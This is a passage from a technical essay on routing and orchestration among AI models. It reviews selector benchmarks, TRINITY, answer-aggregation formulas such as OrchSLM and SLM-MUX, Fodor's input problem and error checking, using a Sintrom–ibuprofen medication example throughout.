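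*Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routing methods, reports that the small selector, which used matrix factorisation, was more efficient than either the classifier or the language model. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this selector achieved 80% of the quality gain from using GPT-4 instead of the weaker Mixtral-8x7B while sending 30% of requests to GPT-4. Random assignment had to send 78% of requests to GPT-4 for the same gain. The models are old, but the result is an early sign that a selector doesn't have to be able to do the tasks it assigns.

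### The routing plateau

Researchers have since proposed many selectors that are more elaborate, usually reporting that each beats its predecessors. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods under the same conditions, on five benchmarks with pools of 9 to 112 models. Averaged over the benchmarks, the best method chose a model that answered correctly 77.01% of the time, compared with 76.95% for kNN. They found no statistically significant differences among the top five methods in the pairs they could test.

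*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) reached a similar conclusion and also found that kNN was 13 to 14 times faster than complex alternatives. When the test requests differed from the training requests, kNN lost 2.63 points, compared with 6.67 for the complex methods.

However, when Lu and colleagues compared the methods with an "oracle", an imaginary selector that always picks a model with the best available answer, even the best methods scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below it. On the researchers' own benchmark, which had a pool of nine models, the best methods scored 68.4% and the oracle 82.7%. An oracle benefits from lucky answers, so the researchers also ran each model ten times and used the majority result. The oracle's score fell only to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap.

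Most of the loss came from hard requests, which few models could answer. A request counted as hard if no more than about 30% of the pool got it right (or no more than three models, in small pools). Hard requests made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the loss. On these requests, the selectors kept choosing the models that were best overall, although the models that could answer were spread more evenly across the pool. The selectors had mostly learned which models were good in general, and much less about which requests suited which model.

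Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 requests to 302,000, used a larger encoder and trained the encoder along with the selector. Together these changes added an average of only 1.24 points across eight methods. With the same extra data and larger encoder, plain kNN matched the average of the eight.

None of the study's selectors was a large language model reasoning about the choice, so the study didn't test whether a general model could get past the plateau by working out what each request requires. Lu and colleagues suspect that the plateau comes from a lack of information in the request rather than from the narrowness of the selectors. Halfway through a problem, a model may make a mistake that nobody could have predicted from the question. They suggest giving selectors part of a model's attempted answer.

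### TRINITY

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a selector that does receive earlier attempts as input. The researchers, mostly at the Japanese company Sakana AI, built it on Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its pool had three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) and four open ones, counting Qwen3-32B twice because it can run with or without extended reasoning.

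The system works on a request in turns. At each turn, Qwen3-0.6B reads the request and everything the other models have written so far. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers it would normally use to predict the next token. TRINITY uses only the hidden state of the second-to-last token and discards any text that Qwen3-0.6B generates. A single layer of weights, called the head, turns this hidden state into ten scores, seven for the models in the pool and three for the roles the chosen model could play.

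The head therefore has 1,024 × (7 + 3) = 10,240 weights, which matches the paper's figure of about 10,000. Xu and colleagues also trained 9,216 numbers that rescale parts of one layer in Qwen3-0.6B, bringing the total to 19,456 trained parameters, or about 0.003% of the model's size.

The three roles are Thinker, Worker and Verifier. A Thinker writes a plan, breaks the problem down or criticises a partial solution. A Worker carries out steps and produces an answer. A Verifier checks the answer and either accepts it, which ends the process, or asks for a revision. In the main experiments, the process also ended if it reached five turns.

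The researchers trained the selector with an evolutionary method. It makes about 32 slightly altered copies of the trained parameters, runs each copy 16 times, and moves the parameters towards the copies that got the most final answers right. The method doesn't need labels for the right model at each turn. Xu and colleagues estimate that collecting such labels for five-turn runs would take around 87 billion calls to the models.

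#### What the experiments found

The controlled experiments limited every model to 4,096 output tokens and minimal reasoning. The table compares TRINITY with altered versions of itself on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and general reasoning questions (RLPR).

| Version | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
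|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.7 | 70.4 |
| Trained head, unchanged Qwen3-0.6B | 55.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 39.8 | 67.9 |
| No Thinker role | 57.8 | 86.2 | 92.8 | 38.0 | 68.7 |
| No roles | 58.3 | 82.0 | 91.6 | 36.2 | 67.0 |
| Hidden state from the last token | 50.9 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 38.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5 at every turn | 59.5 | 75.7 | 90.7 | 37.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at every turn | 46.5 | 83.1 | 79.4 | 43.0 | 63.0 |
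| Gemini 2.5 Pro as the selector | 26.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 26.8 | 53.8 |

Choosing among models raised the average score by at least 4 points over the best version with a single fixed model, which scored 66.0. Using roles added about 3 points. The head alone, on top of an unchanged Qwen3-0.6B, scored within 3 points of the full system.

The last row is close to a swap test for selection. The researchers kept the pool but replaced the tiny trained selector with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more general model. This version scored nearly 17 points lower on average, and lower than using Gemini for every turn. (The paper's text gives this version an average of 64.1, but its four scores average 53.8.) Xu and colleagues attribute the result to Gemini's difficulty keeping track of the properties of seven models. The comparison isn't quite fair, since TRINITY was trained on the pool and Gemini had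 only a prompt. A trained Gemini might have won. But the result is good evidence that selection depends more on experience with the specific pool than on general knowledge.

The best-known TRINITY result comes from a different setup, in which Xu and colleagues removed the limit on output length without retraining. They reported 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a record at the time, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone. The test had 175 problems, so the difference is about four. Much of the benefit also came from taking more turns. TRINITY scored 82.3% with a maximum of two turns, below GPT-5 alone, and 86.3% with six. The trained selector used only the three closed models on this benchmark, so the record is weak evidence of what an open pool could do.

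Xu and colleagues also tested the trained selector on four benchmarks not used in its training. It beat or tied every model in the pool on all four, but by small margins. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 mathematics problems, it scored 50.0%, compared with 46.7% for both Gemini and GPT-5, a difference of one problem. It scored 76.8% on difficult science questions, compared with Gemini's 75.3%, and tied with Claude at 35.8% on a second programming benchmark. These tasks resemble the training tasks, so they are a mild test of transfer. None involved an unfamiliar kind of request, such as the customs question about Sintrom.

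#### What TRINITY leaves to the pool

TRINITY's selector leaves all planning and checking to the models it calls. In one example, a user asks a complicated accounting question about depreciation. The selector calls a Thinker, which breaks the problem into steps, then a Worker, which does the calculation, and then a Verifier, which checks the result and points out edge cases. A Thinker can also recommend which role should come next.

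Large general models still do the decomposition and most of the error checking. If the Sintrom question went to TRINITY, the selector could call GPT-5 as the Thinker, and GPT-5 would supply the fact that Sintrom is a brand name. Removing the Thinker role lowered scores by less than 2 points on average, but this doesn't show that planning is unimportant, because the Workers were also general models and could plan as part of their answers.

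A pool that complied with the narrow-only tier would have no such models. A translator can't act as a Thinker, and a drug-interaction checker can't judge whether a whole answer makes sense. Nobody has shown that TRINITY's method works with a pool of specialists. TRINITY is strong evidence against premise 2 (that the controller must be a general model) if the controller only selects models, but it provides almost no evidence about a controller that must also plan and combine results. Xu and colleagues also list as a limitation that the system can describe plans involving tools but can't yet use any.

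### Whether the selector needs a general backbone

The 10,240-weight head is clearly narrow, but the model that supplies its input, Qwen3-0.6B, is harder to classify. It is a small, general language model, and someone who downloaded TRINITY's selector could remove the head and have an ordinary chat model. A release rule based on training computation might classify Qwen3-0.6B differently from one based on parameter count.

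TRINITY may not need much of that generality. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states, and it identified which of the four training benchmarks a question came from with 100% accuracy. Telling a programming problem from a multiple-choice question takes very little knowledge, and it helps selection because GPT-5 was better at programming and Gemini at mathematics. Predicting which model TRINITY would choose was harder (71% accuracy), so the selector wasn't only recognising the benchmark.

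An encoder that can't generate text might do the same job. Lu and colleagues tried six encoders with their selection methods. Five were small embedding models that cannot hold a conversation, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is a general language model about the size of TRINITY's. The choice of encoder made little difference. For a typical method, the standard deviation of accuracy across encoders was only 0.07 to 0.65 points, depending on the benchmark. Tripling the encoder's size, from about 110 million parameters to 340 million, raised accuracy by 0.13 points.

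An encoder therefore seems to be enough for choosing a model once, but it is less certain that one could replace Qwen3-0.6B in TRINITY. TRINITY's selector has to read a growing transcript and decide, for example, whether an answer is ready for a Verifier. Xu and colleagues also note that a hidden state taken after the model has generated text reflects that text, so the words that TRINITY discards may have improved its choices. They didn't try an encoder, and the large drop from using the last token instead of the second-to-last suggests that the result of trying one would be sensitive to details.

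If an encoder did work, it would suit the narrow-only tier much better than a prompted ChatGPT, because an encoder with its head removed only turns text into numbers. Its abilities would be narrow even though it had learned from text on all sorts of subjects. Aguirre's definition of narrow AI could plausibly cover it.

### Fodor's input problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an older argument that no system can consist of specialists alone. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he criticised massive modularity, the theory that the human mind is made up mostly or entirely of specialised modules. His "input problem" is that whatever assigns inputs to these modules must be less specialised than they are. A module in his sense is typically fast, automatic and limited to one kind of input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes informational encapsulation,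 the inability to draw on information held elsewhere in the mind, as more or less essential to a module.

The philosopher Murray Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, sets out the argument using a mind with two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Each module switches on when it receives a representation with the right formal label, so something has to attach the labels. If a single mechanism labels both shapes, it handles a wider range of inputs than either module, and the mind is not made only of equally specialised parts. If each shape has its own labelling mechanism, something must already have sent the triangles to one and the squares to the other. The same question then arises about that earlier sorting, and so on without end.

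The senses could stop the regress by doing the first sorting, but Fodor thought this was implausible for abstract categories. His example was the module for detecting cheats proposed by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Before the module can check for cheating, something has to recognise, often from subtle cues, that a social exchange is taking place. Fodor doubted that an encapsulated module could do this reliably, because it would have to work out the best explanation of a situation, and almost any belief might be relevant to that.

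The anthropologist Clark Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, replied that nothing has to sort the inputs in advance. He compared modules to the enzymes in a cell. An enzyme is surrounded by thousands of kinds of molecule but acts only on those that fit its shape, then releases the product for other enzymes to use. Modules could likewise share access to a common pool of information, each processing only what matches its template. They could also attach tags that change how other modules treat a piece of information.

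A routed system could get its specialists in the right order this way, without a controller. Suppose the interaction checker accepts only words on its list of active ingredients. It ignores "Sintrom", which isn't on the list. A converter that recognises brand names accepts "Sintrom" and returns "acenocoumarol", which the checker then accepts. This works only because somebody gave the checker a more precise template than "any text", the only template TaskBench's text tools had.

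*Modularity in Cognition*, a 2006 paper by Barrett and Kurzban, points out that a mechanism can have access to a wide range of information and still process only a narrow kind, or process it in only one way. Fodor is right that his sorter needs wide access, but he has not shown that it needs to be good at anything besides sorting.

Selectors for AI models are an example. Both kNN and TRINITY's head take requests on any subject, so in Fodor's sense they are less specialised than a translator or a drug checker. But kNN only compares lists of numbers and counts successes. The input problem therefore does not support premise 2, which requires a general model, not just a component that accepts all inputs.

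This doesn't refute Fodor, who could count every selector as the less specialised mechanism he predicted. The encoder's broad training helps his case, since the similarities that kNN relies on come from exposure to text of all kinds. His doubt about subtle cues also resembles the routing plateau, in which selectors sorted easy requests well but did badly when the right choice depended on the details. *On the input problem for massive modularity*, another reply to Fodor, argues that a wholly modular mind involves no contradiction and that recognising inputs is a real practical difficulty but "a problem for everyone". Gemini's poor performance as a selector fits that view. Still, the pools in these experiments contained general models rather than modules, and success in engineering is weak evidence about how human minds work.

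### How selection fails

#### New specialists

A classifier has a fixed list of outputs, so to add a drug-interaction checker to TRINITY's pool, a developer would have to add another 1,024 weights to the head and retrain it. A kNN selector needs no retraining, but the developer has to run the new model on the stored samples. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes a way to handle new models that takes less work. It groups sample requests into clusters and represents each model by a list of features measured on those samples, so that a selector can compare models that developers add later.

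A controller that reads descriptions can choose a new specialist as soon as someone publishes a description of it, without any test results, as ChatGPT could in HuggingGPT. NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra, a smaller trained controller, also selects from descriptions, and its developers tested it with models absent from its training. For an open pool where strangers add models every day, the ability to choose models from their descriptions may be the best reason to want a controller that understands language well.

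#### Misleading descriptions

Relying on descriptions has its own risks. A description such as "extracts key entities from text" sounds right for finding an active ingredient, but the model may find only people and organisations. Developers also have an incentive to exaggerate, and a malicious one could write a description to attract requests containing medical or financial details. HuggingGPT's use of download counts offers little protection, because a popular extractor can still be the wrong one for medicine labels.

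Broad knowledge could help a controller notice an implausible claim in a model's description, but testing is more reliable. If a developer runs each extractor on 50 medicine labels, the people-and-organisations model will fail on nearly all of them, regardless of its description. A selector that uses measured results ignores descriptions, but it can still choose the wrong model if the samples are unrepresentative, for example if all 50 labels are in English and the user's box is in Spanish.

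#### Requests that fit no model

A selector that picks the highest-scoring model will always pick one, even when every score is low. HuggingGPT's pool had no interaction checker, so a selector given that subtask might have sent it to a general question-answering model, which could have produced a confident but wrong answer about ibuprofen.

Even in pools of capable general models, it is common for no model to give a good enough answer. On Lu and colleagues' benchmark with nine models, the oracle scored 82.7%, so no selector could have gained the remaining 17 points or so.

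Li suggests two warning signs that a kNN selector can detect with little computation. One is an unusually large distance between the new request and its neighbours, which means that the developer has few samples like it. The other is that the best model differs from one neighbour to another. Either could trigger a fallback, such as asking the user for more information, declining to answer or passing the request to a stronger model. Under the narrow-only tier, the stronger model would probably have to be a hosted one. A selector with no general knowledge can still detect that a request is unfamiliar, but it can't tell whether the pool can handle it.

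## Combining results and noticing errors

Once the specialists have run, the controller must turn their several outputs into one reply. This can involve choosing among the outputs, combining them and checking them for errors.

Choosing means picking one of several answers to the same question. If two text readers process the photograph of the Sintrom box and one returns "4 mg" and the other "40 mg", the controller has to pick one. Joining means combining answers to different questions. The extractor supplies the ingredient and the interaction checker supplies a warning about bleeding, and the controller has to combine them to tell the user whether to take the ibuprofen.

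Checking means noticing that a result is wrong, or correct but irrelevant. Many tablets contain lactose as a filler. If the extractor returns "lactose", the interaction checker will correctly report no interaction between lactose and ibuprofen. The controller then has to notice that this result doesn't show whether Sintrom is safe to take with ibuprofen.

### Choosing with a formula

Choosing is the easiest of these jobs to measure, because researchers can use questions with known answers. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, tested how well a formula can choose without any information about the subject. Seven small language models answered each question without seeing each other's answers. Six were general models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the seventh, DeepSeek-Math-7B, specialises in mathematics. Each model answered many times, and the formula used 20 attempts from each.

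For each candidate answer *a*, the formula computes a score and picks the answer with the highest:

*W(a)* = α · Agg[*M(i, a)* · *r(i)* · *P(i, a)*] + (1 − α) · Sum[*r(i)* · *P(i, a)*]

Agg and Sum both run over the models *i*. *P(i, a)* is the share of model *i*'s attempts that gave answer *a*. The other parts control three things:

- Trust in each model, *r(i)*, is the model's past accuracy raised to a power κ, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. When κ is 0, all models count equally. As κ grows, nearly all the weight goes to the most accurate model.
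- Agg controls how support adds up. It either sums the support from all models or takes only the strongest single supporter (Max).
- α controls which agreement counts. *M(i, a)* is 1 if *a* is model *i*'s most frequent answer and 0 otherwise, so when α is 1, only support for each model's favourite answer counts. When α is 0, every attempt counts.

Suppose we ask three models, ten times each, whether someone taking acenocoumarol can also take ibuprofen. The right answer is no, but two of the three models answer yes more often than no.

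| Model | Past accuracy | "No" | "Yes" | "Depends on the dose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Different settings of the formula give different results:

| Setting | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt counts, equal trust (α = 0, κ = 0) | 0.37 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Favourites only, summed, equal trust (α = 1, κ = 0, Sum) | 0.30 | 0.47 | Yes |
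| Favourites only, strongest supporter, equal trust (α = 1, κ = 0, Max) | 0.30 | 0.27 | No |
| Every attempt counts, trust by accuracy (α = 0, κ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |

The Max setting picks the right answer because A repeated its answer more often than the others. The Trust by accuracy setting picks it because A has the best accuracy record. Neither setting uses information about blood thinners, and if A had consistently given a wrong answer while B and C were right, both could have overruled a correct majority.

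### The gap between available and selected answers

Zhang and Yao compared how often the formula chose the right answer with how often at least one model had it. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The first three columns of figures are percentages. The last column is the formula's gain over the best single model, in percentage points, when the researchers chose the formula's settings using other questions.

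| Benchmark | Some model right | Best single model | Formula, best settings | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 78.5 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.2 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 97.6 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 85.4 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 0.0 |

On GPQA, a right answer was available for 78.5% of questions, but the formula selected it for only 43.3%. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, where the corresponding figures were 85.4% and 79.4%.

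Both GPQA figures are too high. The researchers tried about 800 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on the test questions. When they chose the settings on separate questions, the formula scored 41.2% on GPQA and 78.7% on MATH-500, almost the same as the best single model. The 78.5% overstates what the models knew because GPQA questions have four options, so at least one of seven models guessing at random would pick the right answer 87% of the time.

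MATH-500 has no options to guess from, so a correct answer from at least one model in the pool is better evidence of ability. But the formula did well on it mainly by matching Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest model in the pool. At the formula's best setting, the two gave the same answer on 99.7% of questions. With equal trust in every model, the formula's best score was only 73.4%.

Agreement between models was also a much better guide to correctness in mathematics than in science. In a test with six of the models, Zhang and Yao measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had more support from the other models than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 90% of the time on MATH-500 but 60% on GPQA, while chance would give 50%. A model's consistency across its own repeated answers was an even weaker signal on GPQA, at 53%.

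Lu and colleagues had suggested that selectors might improve on the routing plateau if they could see part of a model's attempted answer. Zhang and Yao's formula used all the final answers, though not the reasoning behind them, and a large gap remained. A component with no knowledge of the subject can therefore select answers about as accurately as the best model in the pool produces them, but it has trouble doing much better.

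### SLM-MUX

*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system with a simpler rule, close to the Max setting with equal trust. Each model answers a question several times, usually three in the main experiments, and the system picks the most frequent answer from the model whose answers were most consistent. Past accuracy breaks ties. In one example, a word problem about savings, Gemma 2 27B gave the right answer all three times, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8×7B gave it about a third of the time. The system picked Gemma's answer.

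With those three models, the system scored 61.8% on MATH, compared with 58.0% for the best single model taking a majority vote over its own attempts. It scored 87.8% on GSM8K, compared with 86.8%, but did no better on GPQA (42.1%, compared with 42.4%). Pairing a specialist model with a general one also raised scores, from 58.8% to 62.2% on MATH-500 with a mathematics model and from 89.3% to 93.9% on a coding benchmark with a programming model. In both pairs, though, the two models were answering the same question.

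Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the rule. It assumes that each question has one right answer and that wrong answers are scattered, so that a model repeats itself mostly when it is right. With *K* models, *N* attempts each, and a difference γ between the best model's chance of being right and the next best model's, the probability of picking the best model is at least

1 − 2(*K* − 1) · exp(−*N*γ²/2)

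For three models and a difference of 0.2, this bound reaches 95% at about 220 attempts per model. The experiments used two to nine, so the bound doesn't explain their results by itself. The assumption that errors are scattered is a bigger problem, because people share misconceptions and models learn from text that people wrote. A model that has learned that ibuprofen is harmless with any prescription could repeat that error on every attempt.

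The rule also depends on having models of similar quality. When Zhang and Yao applied it to their own pool, it did worse than the best single model on all four benchmarks, by more than 6 points on GPQA.

#### Discussion between small models

The models can instead discuss their answers and correct each other. Wang and colleagues found that this made small models worse. On MATH, the best of the three small models scored 56.8% alone, but the group scored 51.6% after a debate. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved slightly with debate, from 90.4% to 90.8%.

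The researchers used a language model to classify the small models' 242 failed debates, and it attributed 144 to groupthink, in which models adopt a wrong answer because others have given it. The classification could be unreliable, but the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on it. Small general models can therefore be poor at noticing each other's errors, so a controller isn't necessarily a good checker just because it is general.

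### Why accuracy peaks with a few models

Zhang and Yao report that accuracy usually peaked with three or four models, although the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly kept rising as they added more. Each new model adds some right answers that the others missed, but it also adds wrong ones. If it repeats a wrong answer consistently, that answer gains support and the right one becomes harder to pick out.

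Under a rule that treated all models as equally reliable, a pool of Qwen, Phi and Gemma scored 43.9% on GPQA. Adding DeepSeek-Math, a mathematics specialist, raised the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly from 65.2% to 68.2%, but lowered the pool's score to 37.4%. On GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, the best pool included DeepSeek-Math. Because a specialist can help in its own field but lower accuracy outside it, a controller that collects rival answers still has to select suitable models first.

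The exact position of the peak is less certain, because seven models can form 35 pools of three and 35 of four, but only one of seven. The highest of 35 noisy scores will usually beat a single score, even if pool size makes no difference. When the researchers chose both the pool and the settings on separate questions, small pools clearly beat the full pool on GSM8K (93.1% to 91.5%) but scored slightly lower on GPQA and MATH-500. Removing weak models may do little to improve a formula that already gives them little weight.

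The SLM-MUX experiments are better evidence of a peak, because Wang and colleagues used validation questions to choose a group for each number of models, then tested that group on different questions. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one model to 51.8% with three, then fell to 45.2% with five. On MATH, accuracy also peaked with three models, at 81.1%, but fell by less than half a percentage point with five.

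The search used to choose the groups scored each one by how many questions its models could answer between them, minus a penalty for each question where one model was consistently wrong while another was right. This search needs only questions with known answers, so a developer could run it in advance, without a general model in the controller.

### Aggregators that read the answers

A formula combines the models' answers without using the reasoning behind them. A trained aggregator can use both the answers and the reasoning, and it can write a new answer if none of the candidates is good enough.

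*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) describes an early system for combining answers from several models. Eleven open models answered each request, and a small trained network compared all 55 pairs of answers. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, then read the top three answers and wrote a combined one. ChatGPT ranked the combined answer 3.2 on average among 12 methods, compared with 3.9 for the best single model.

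A small model has merged answers into one that ChatGPT ranked higher, but a higher ranking doesn't mean the answer is correct. If two of three candidate answers said that ibuprofen was safe with Sintrom, a well-written summary of all three could rank highly and still be dangerous.

Later work on small aggregators measured correctness. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained AggLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows results on the AIME 2025 competition (AIME25), in percentages.

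| Method | Solutions from a 1.7B model | Solutions from an 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no aggregation | 35.7 | 69.3 |
| Majority vote | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Same 1.7B aggregator without the training | 44.9 | 76.7 |
| AggLM | 50.0 | 79.7 |
| At least one solution correct | 61.4 | 83.5 |

With solutions from the 1.7B model, AggLM closed about a quarter of the gap between majority voting and picking a correct answer whenever one was available. It gained most when the solutions varied widely, which is when a vote is least reliable. It also beat majority voting on solutions from a model nearly five times its size. The margin was larger on another competition, HMMT24, where AggLM scored 53.0% and majority voting scored 44.6%. An aggregator can therefore be weaker than the models whose answers it combines.

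The mix of training examples affected AggLM's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues called an example hard if the majority answer was wrong. When they trained only on hard examples, AggLM scored 46.1% on AIME25, and when they added every easy example they had, it scored 46.7%. It reached 50.0% with one easy example for every two hard ones. An aggregator needs practice both at overruling a wrong majority and at accepting a correct one.

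AggLM is better evidence than OrchSLM that a small component can choose well, but mathematics suits it. A reader can often find an error in a solution by following the steps, without outside facts, while a wrong explanation of a drug interaction may have no visible error except a false statement about a drug. AggLM's training also relied on about 446,000 examples with known answers, so that software could mark each attempt. Like the small decomposers, AggLM began as a general language model, Qwen3-1.7B, so it doesn't show that an aggregator could do without general training.

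### Joining different partial results

In all of these experiments, the models answered the same question. The specialists in a routed system more often answer different questions, and the scores for choosing among answers are weak evidence of how well a small component could combine those outputs.

For the Sintrom request, combining the results can be almost mechanical. A template such as "This medicine contains [ingredient]. [Warning from the interaction checker]" would produce a usable reply, and a translator could put it in the user's language. Filling in the template requires no knowledge of pharmacology, because whoever wrote it already knew how the ingredient and the warning were related.

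A question about a child's dose is harder. Suppose the leaflet for another medicine gives a dose of 15 mg per kg, the extractor finds that each tablet contains 500 mg, and the user says the child weighs 20 kg. The dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg, so a whole tablet is too much. If the plan includes a calculation step, ordinary software can do the arithmetic. If the plan only collects the three numbers, the component that writes the reply has to work out how to combine them.

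How hard it is to combine the results therefore depends largely on the plan. If the planner records what each result is for, little remains for the last step except wording. Even then, the component that writes the reply could leave out a condition, such as "unless your doctor has told you otherwise". In the HuggingGPT experiments, small controllers seemed to lose a lot of performance after planning, but the human evaluation didn't separate combining results from the other later steps, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from writing the reply.

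### Noticing that a result is wrong

#### Disagreement as a warning

The cheapest check is to run two or more models on the same subtask and see whether they agree. Zhang and Yao's results show how well this works in different subjects. They grouped questions by how many pairs of models disagreed, and the table gives the formula's accuracy in the groups with the least and most disagreement.

| Benchmark | At most 20% of pairs disagree | More than 80% of pairs disagree |
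|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.0 | 45.6 |
| MATH-500 | 98.6 | 50.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.0 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 52.5 | 37.2 |

In mathematics, near-unanimous answers were almost always right, so a controller could accept them and flag the rest. On GPQA, near-unanimous answers were right only about half the time, although few questions had them. Agreement is least useful in subjects where several models are likely to make the same mistake.

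This check can catch the conflict between the two readings of the box, "4 mg" and "40 mg". The controller can then ask the user for a clearer photograph without knowing which strength exists. But the check can't catch an error that both models make, and it can't be used if the pool has only one model for the subtask.

#### External checkers

Sometimes ordinary software can decide whether a result is correct. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a test of a dose calculator could enter 15 mg per kilogram and 20 kilograms and check that the output is 300 mg. A proof checker verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by an allowed rule. A database constraint rejects any value that breaks a stated rule. If the database lists Sintrom only in strengths of 1 mg and 4 mg, the constraint will reject "40 mg".

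None of these checkers needs broad knowledge, because somebody has specified exactly what counts as correct. They can also be stricter than a general model, which might accept a plausible proof with a missing step. For tasks such as programming, formal mathematics and filling in structured records, a narrow controller with good checkers could catch many errors that a general controller would miss.

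But a checker can only apply the criterion it has. A program can pass every test and fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one the user wanted. In the lactose example, lactose is a real ingredient, the box lists it, and the interaction result is correct, so the reply could satisfy every constraint and still tell a person on a blood thinner that ibuprofen was fine.

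A designer could prevent this error by also requiring the ingredient to be active. Other errors would remain, such as reading the wrong box in a photograph that shows two, but a check for multiple boxes would catch that too. Each rule is simple once somebody has thought of it, so broad knowledge is useful mainly for errors that nobody has anticipated. For example, a general model might notice that a box of vitamins is out of place in a question about blood thinners, even if no rule mentions vitamins.

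#### Specialist verifiers

A specialist verifier is a model trained to judge one kind of result. It could handle some cases that fixed rules miss but that don't require a general model. A pharmacy verifier might learn from thousands of labelled examples that lactose is rarely the ingredient a user is asking about, without anyone writing that rule.

The AceMath reward models, which score solutions to mathematics problems, are verifiers of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues compared them with AggLM. On AIME25, choosing the solution that the 72-billion-parameter version scored highest gave 40.4% accuracy, compared with 45.9% for a majority vote and 50.0% for AggLM. The verifier did better than the vote on weaker solutions, which the 1.7B model wrote without extended reasoning. On the 2024 edition of the competition, its choices among these were 26.3% accurate, compared with 18.1% for the vote.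 Even a large, specialised verifier can therefore do worse than a majority vote, and one that improves accuracy with a weak model can reduce it with a stronger one.

Specialist verifiers could probably catch many errors within a single step, such as a misread strength or the wrong ingredient, because developers can collect examples with known answers. They are less promising for errors between steps. In the lactose example, the interaction checker's result would pass a verifier that checked only that step. To find the problem, a verifier would have to compare the result with the original request, which would require broad knowledge if requests can be about anything.

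TRINITY uses large general models in its Verifier role, which judges whole answers. AggLM shows that a much smaller model can learn to judge and repair complete solutions in one subject, and a developer with enough reliable answers to train on could try the same for medicines. When a request falls outside the subjects it was trained to judge, a narrow system could still tell the user that the answer hasn't been checked. It would leave more questions unresolved than a general controller might, but it wouldn't present "no known interaction" as an assurance of safety.

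## Planning for goals the designer did not foresee

The decomposition experiments left open whether a narrowly trained controller can plan for a kind of request absent from its training. A relevant mathematical result shows that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings. If this result applies to controllers, it is the strongest argument in principle for premise 2, that the controller must be a general model.

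*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that agents that can carry out long sequences of steps towards many goals must have an internal model of how the world works. This bears on an old dispute in robotics and AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model.

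### Environments, goals and failure rates

In the theorem, an environment is a list of states, a list of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. For a routed system, one state might be "photograph received but not yet read", and one action might be "send it to the text reader". The next state is then either "readable text" or "unreadable text". If the reader succeeds on 30% of such photographs, the probability of moving to "readable text" is 0.3.

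A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action immediately, on the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain, and the goal depth *n* is the number of subgoals in it. "Read the box, then find the ingredient, then get an interaction result" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer.

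The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 48% of the time. Even an agent with a δ of 0 can fail often if the goal is hard.

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of each transition probability in the environment, with a limit on the error.

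### Theorem 1

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to *n*, where *n* is more than 1. Theorem 1 states that anyone who can see the agent's choices can calculate an estimate of any transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and *n* = 11, this is √(0.5/8), or 0.25. The table shows the result for other values.

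| *P* | δ | *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 11 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 101 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 101 | 0.016 |

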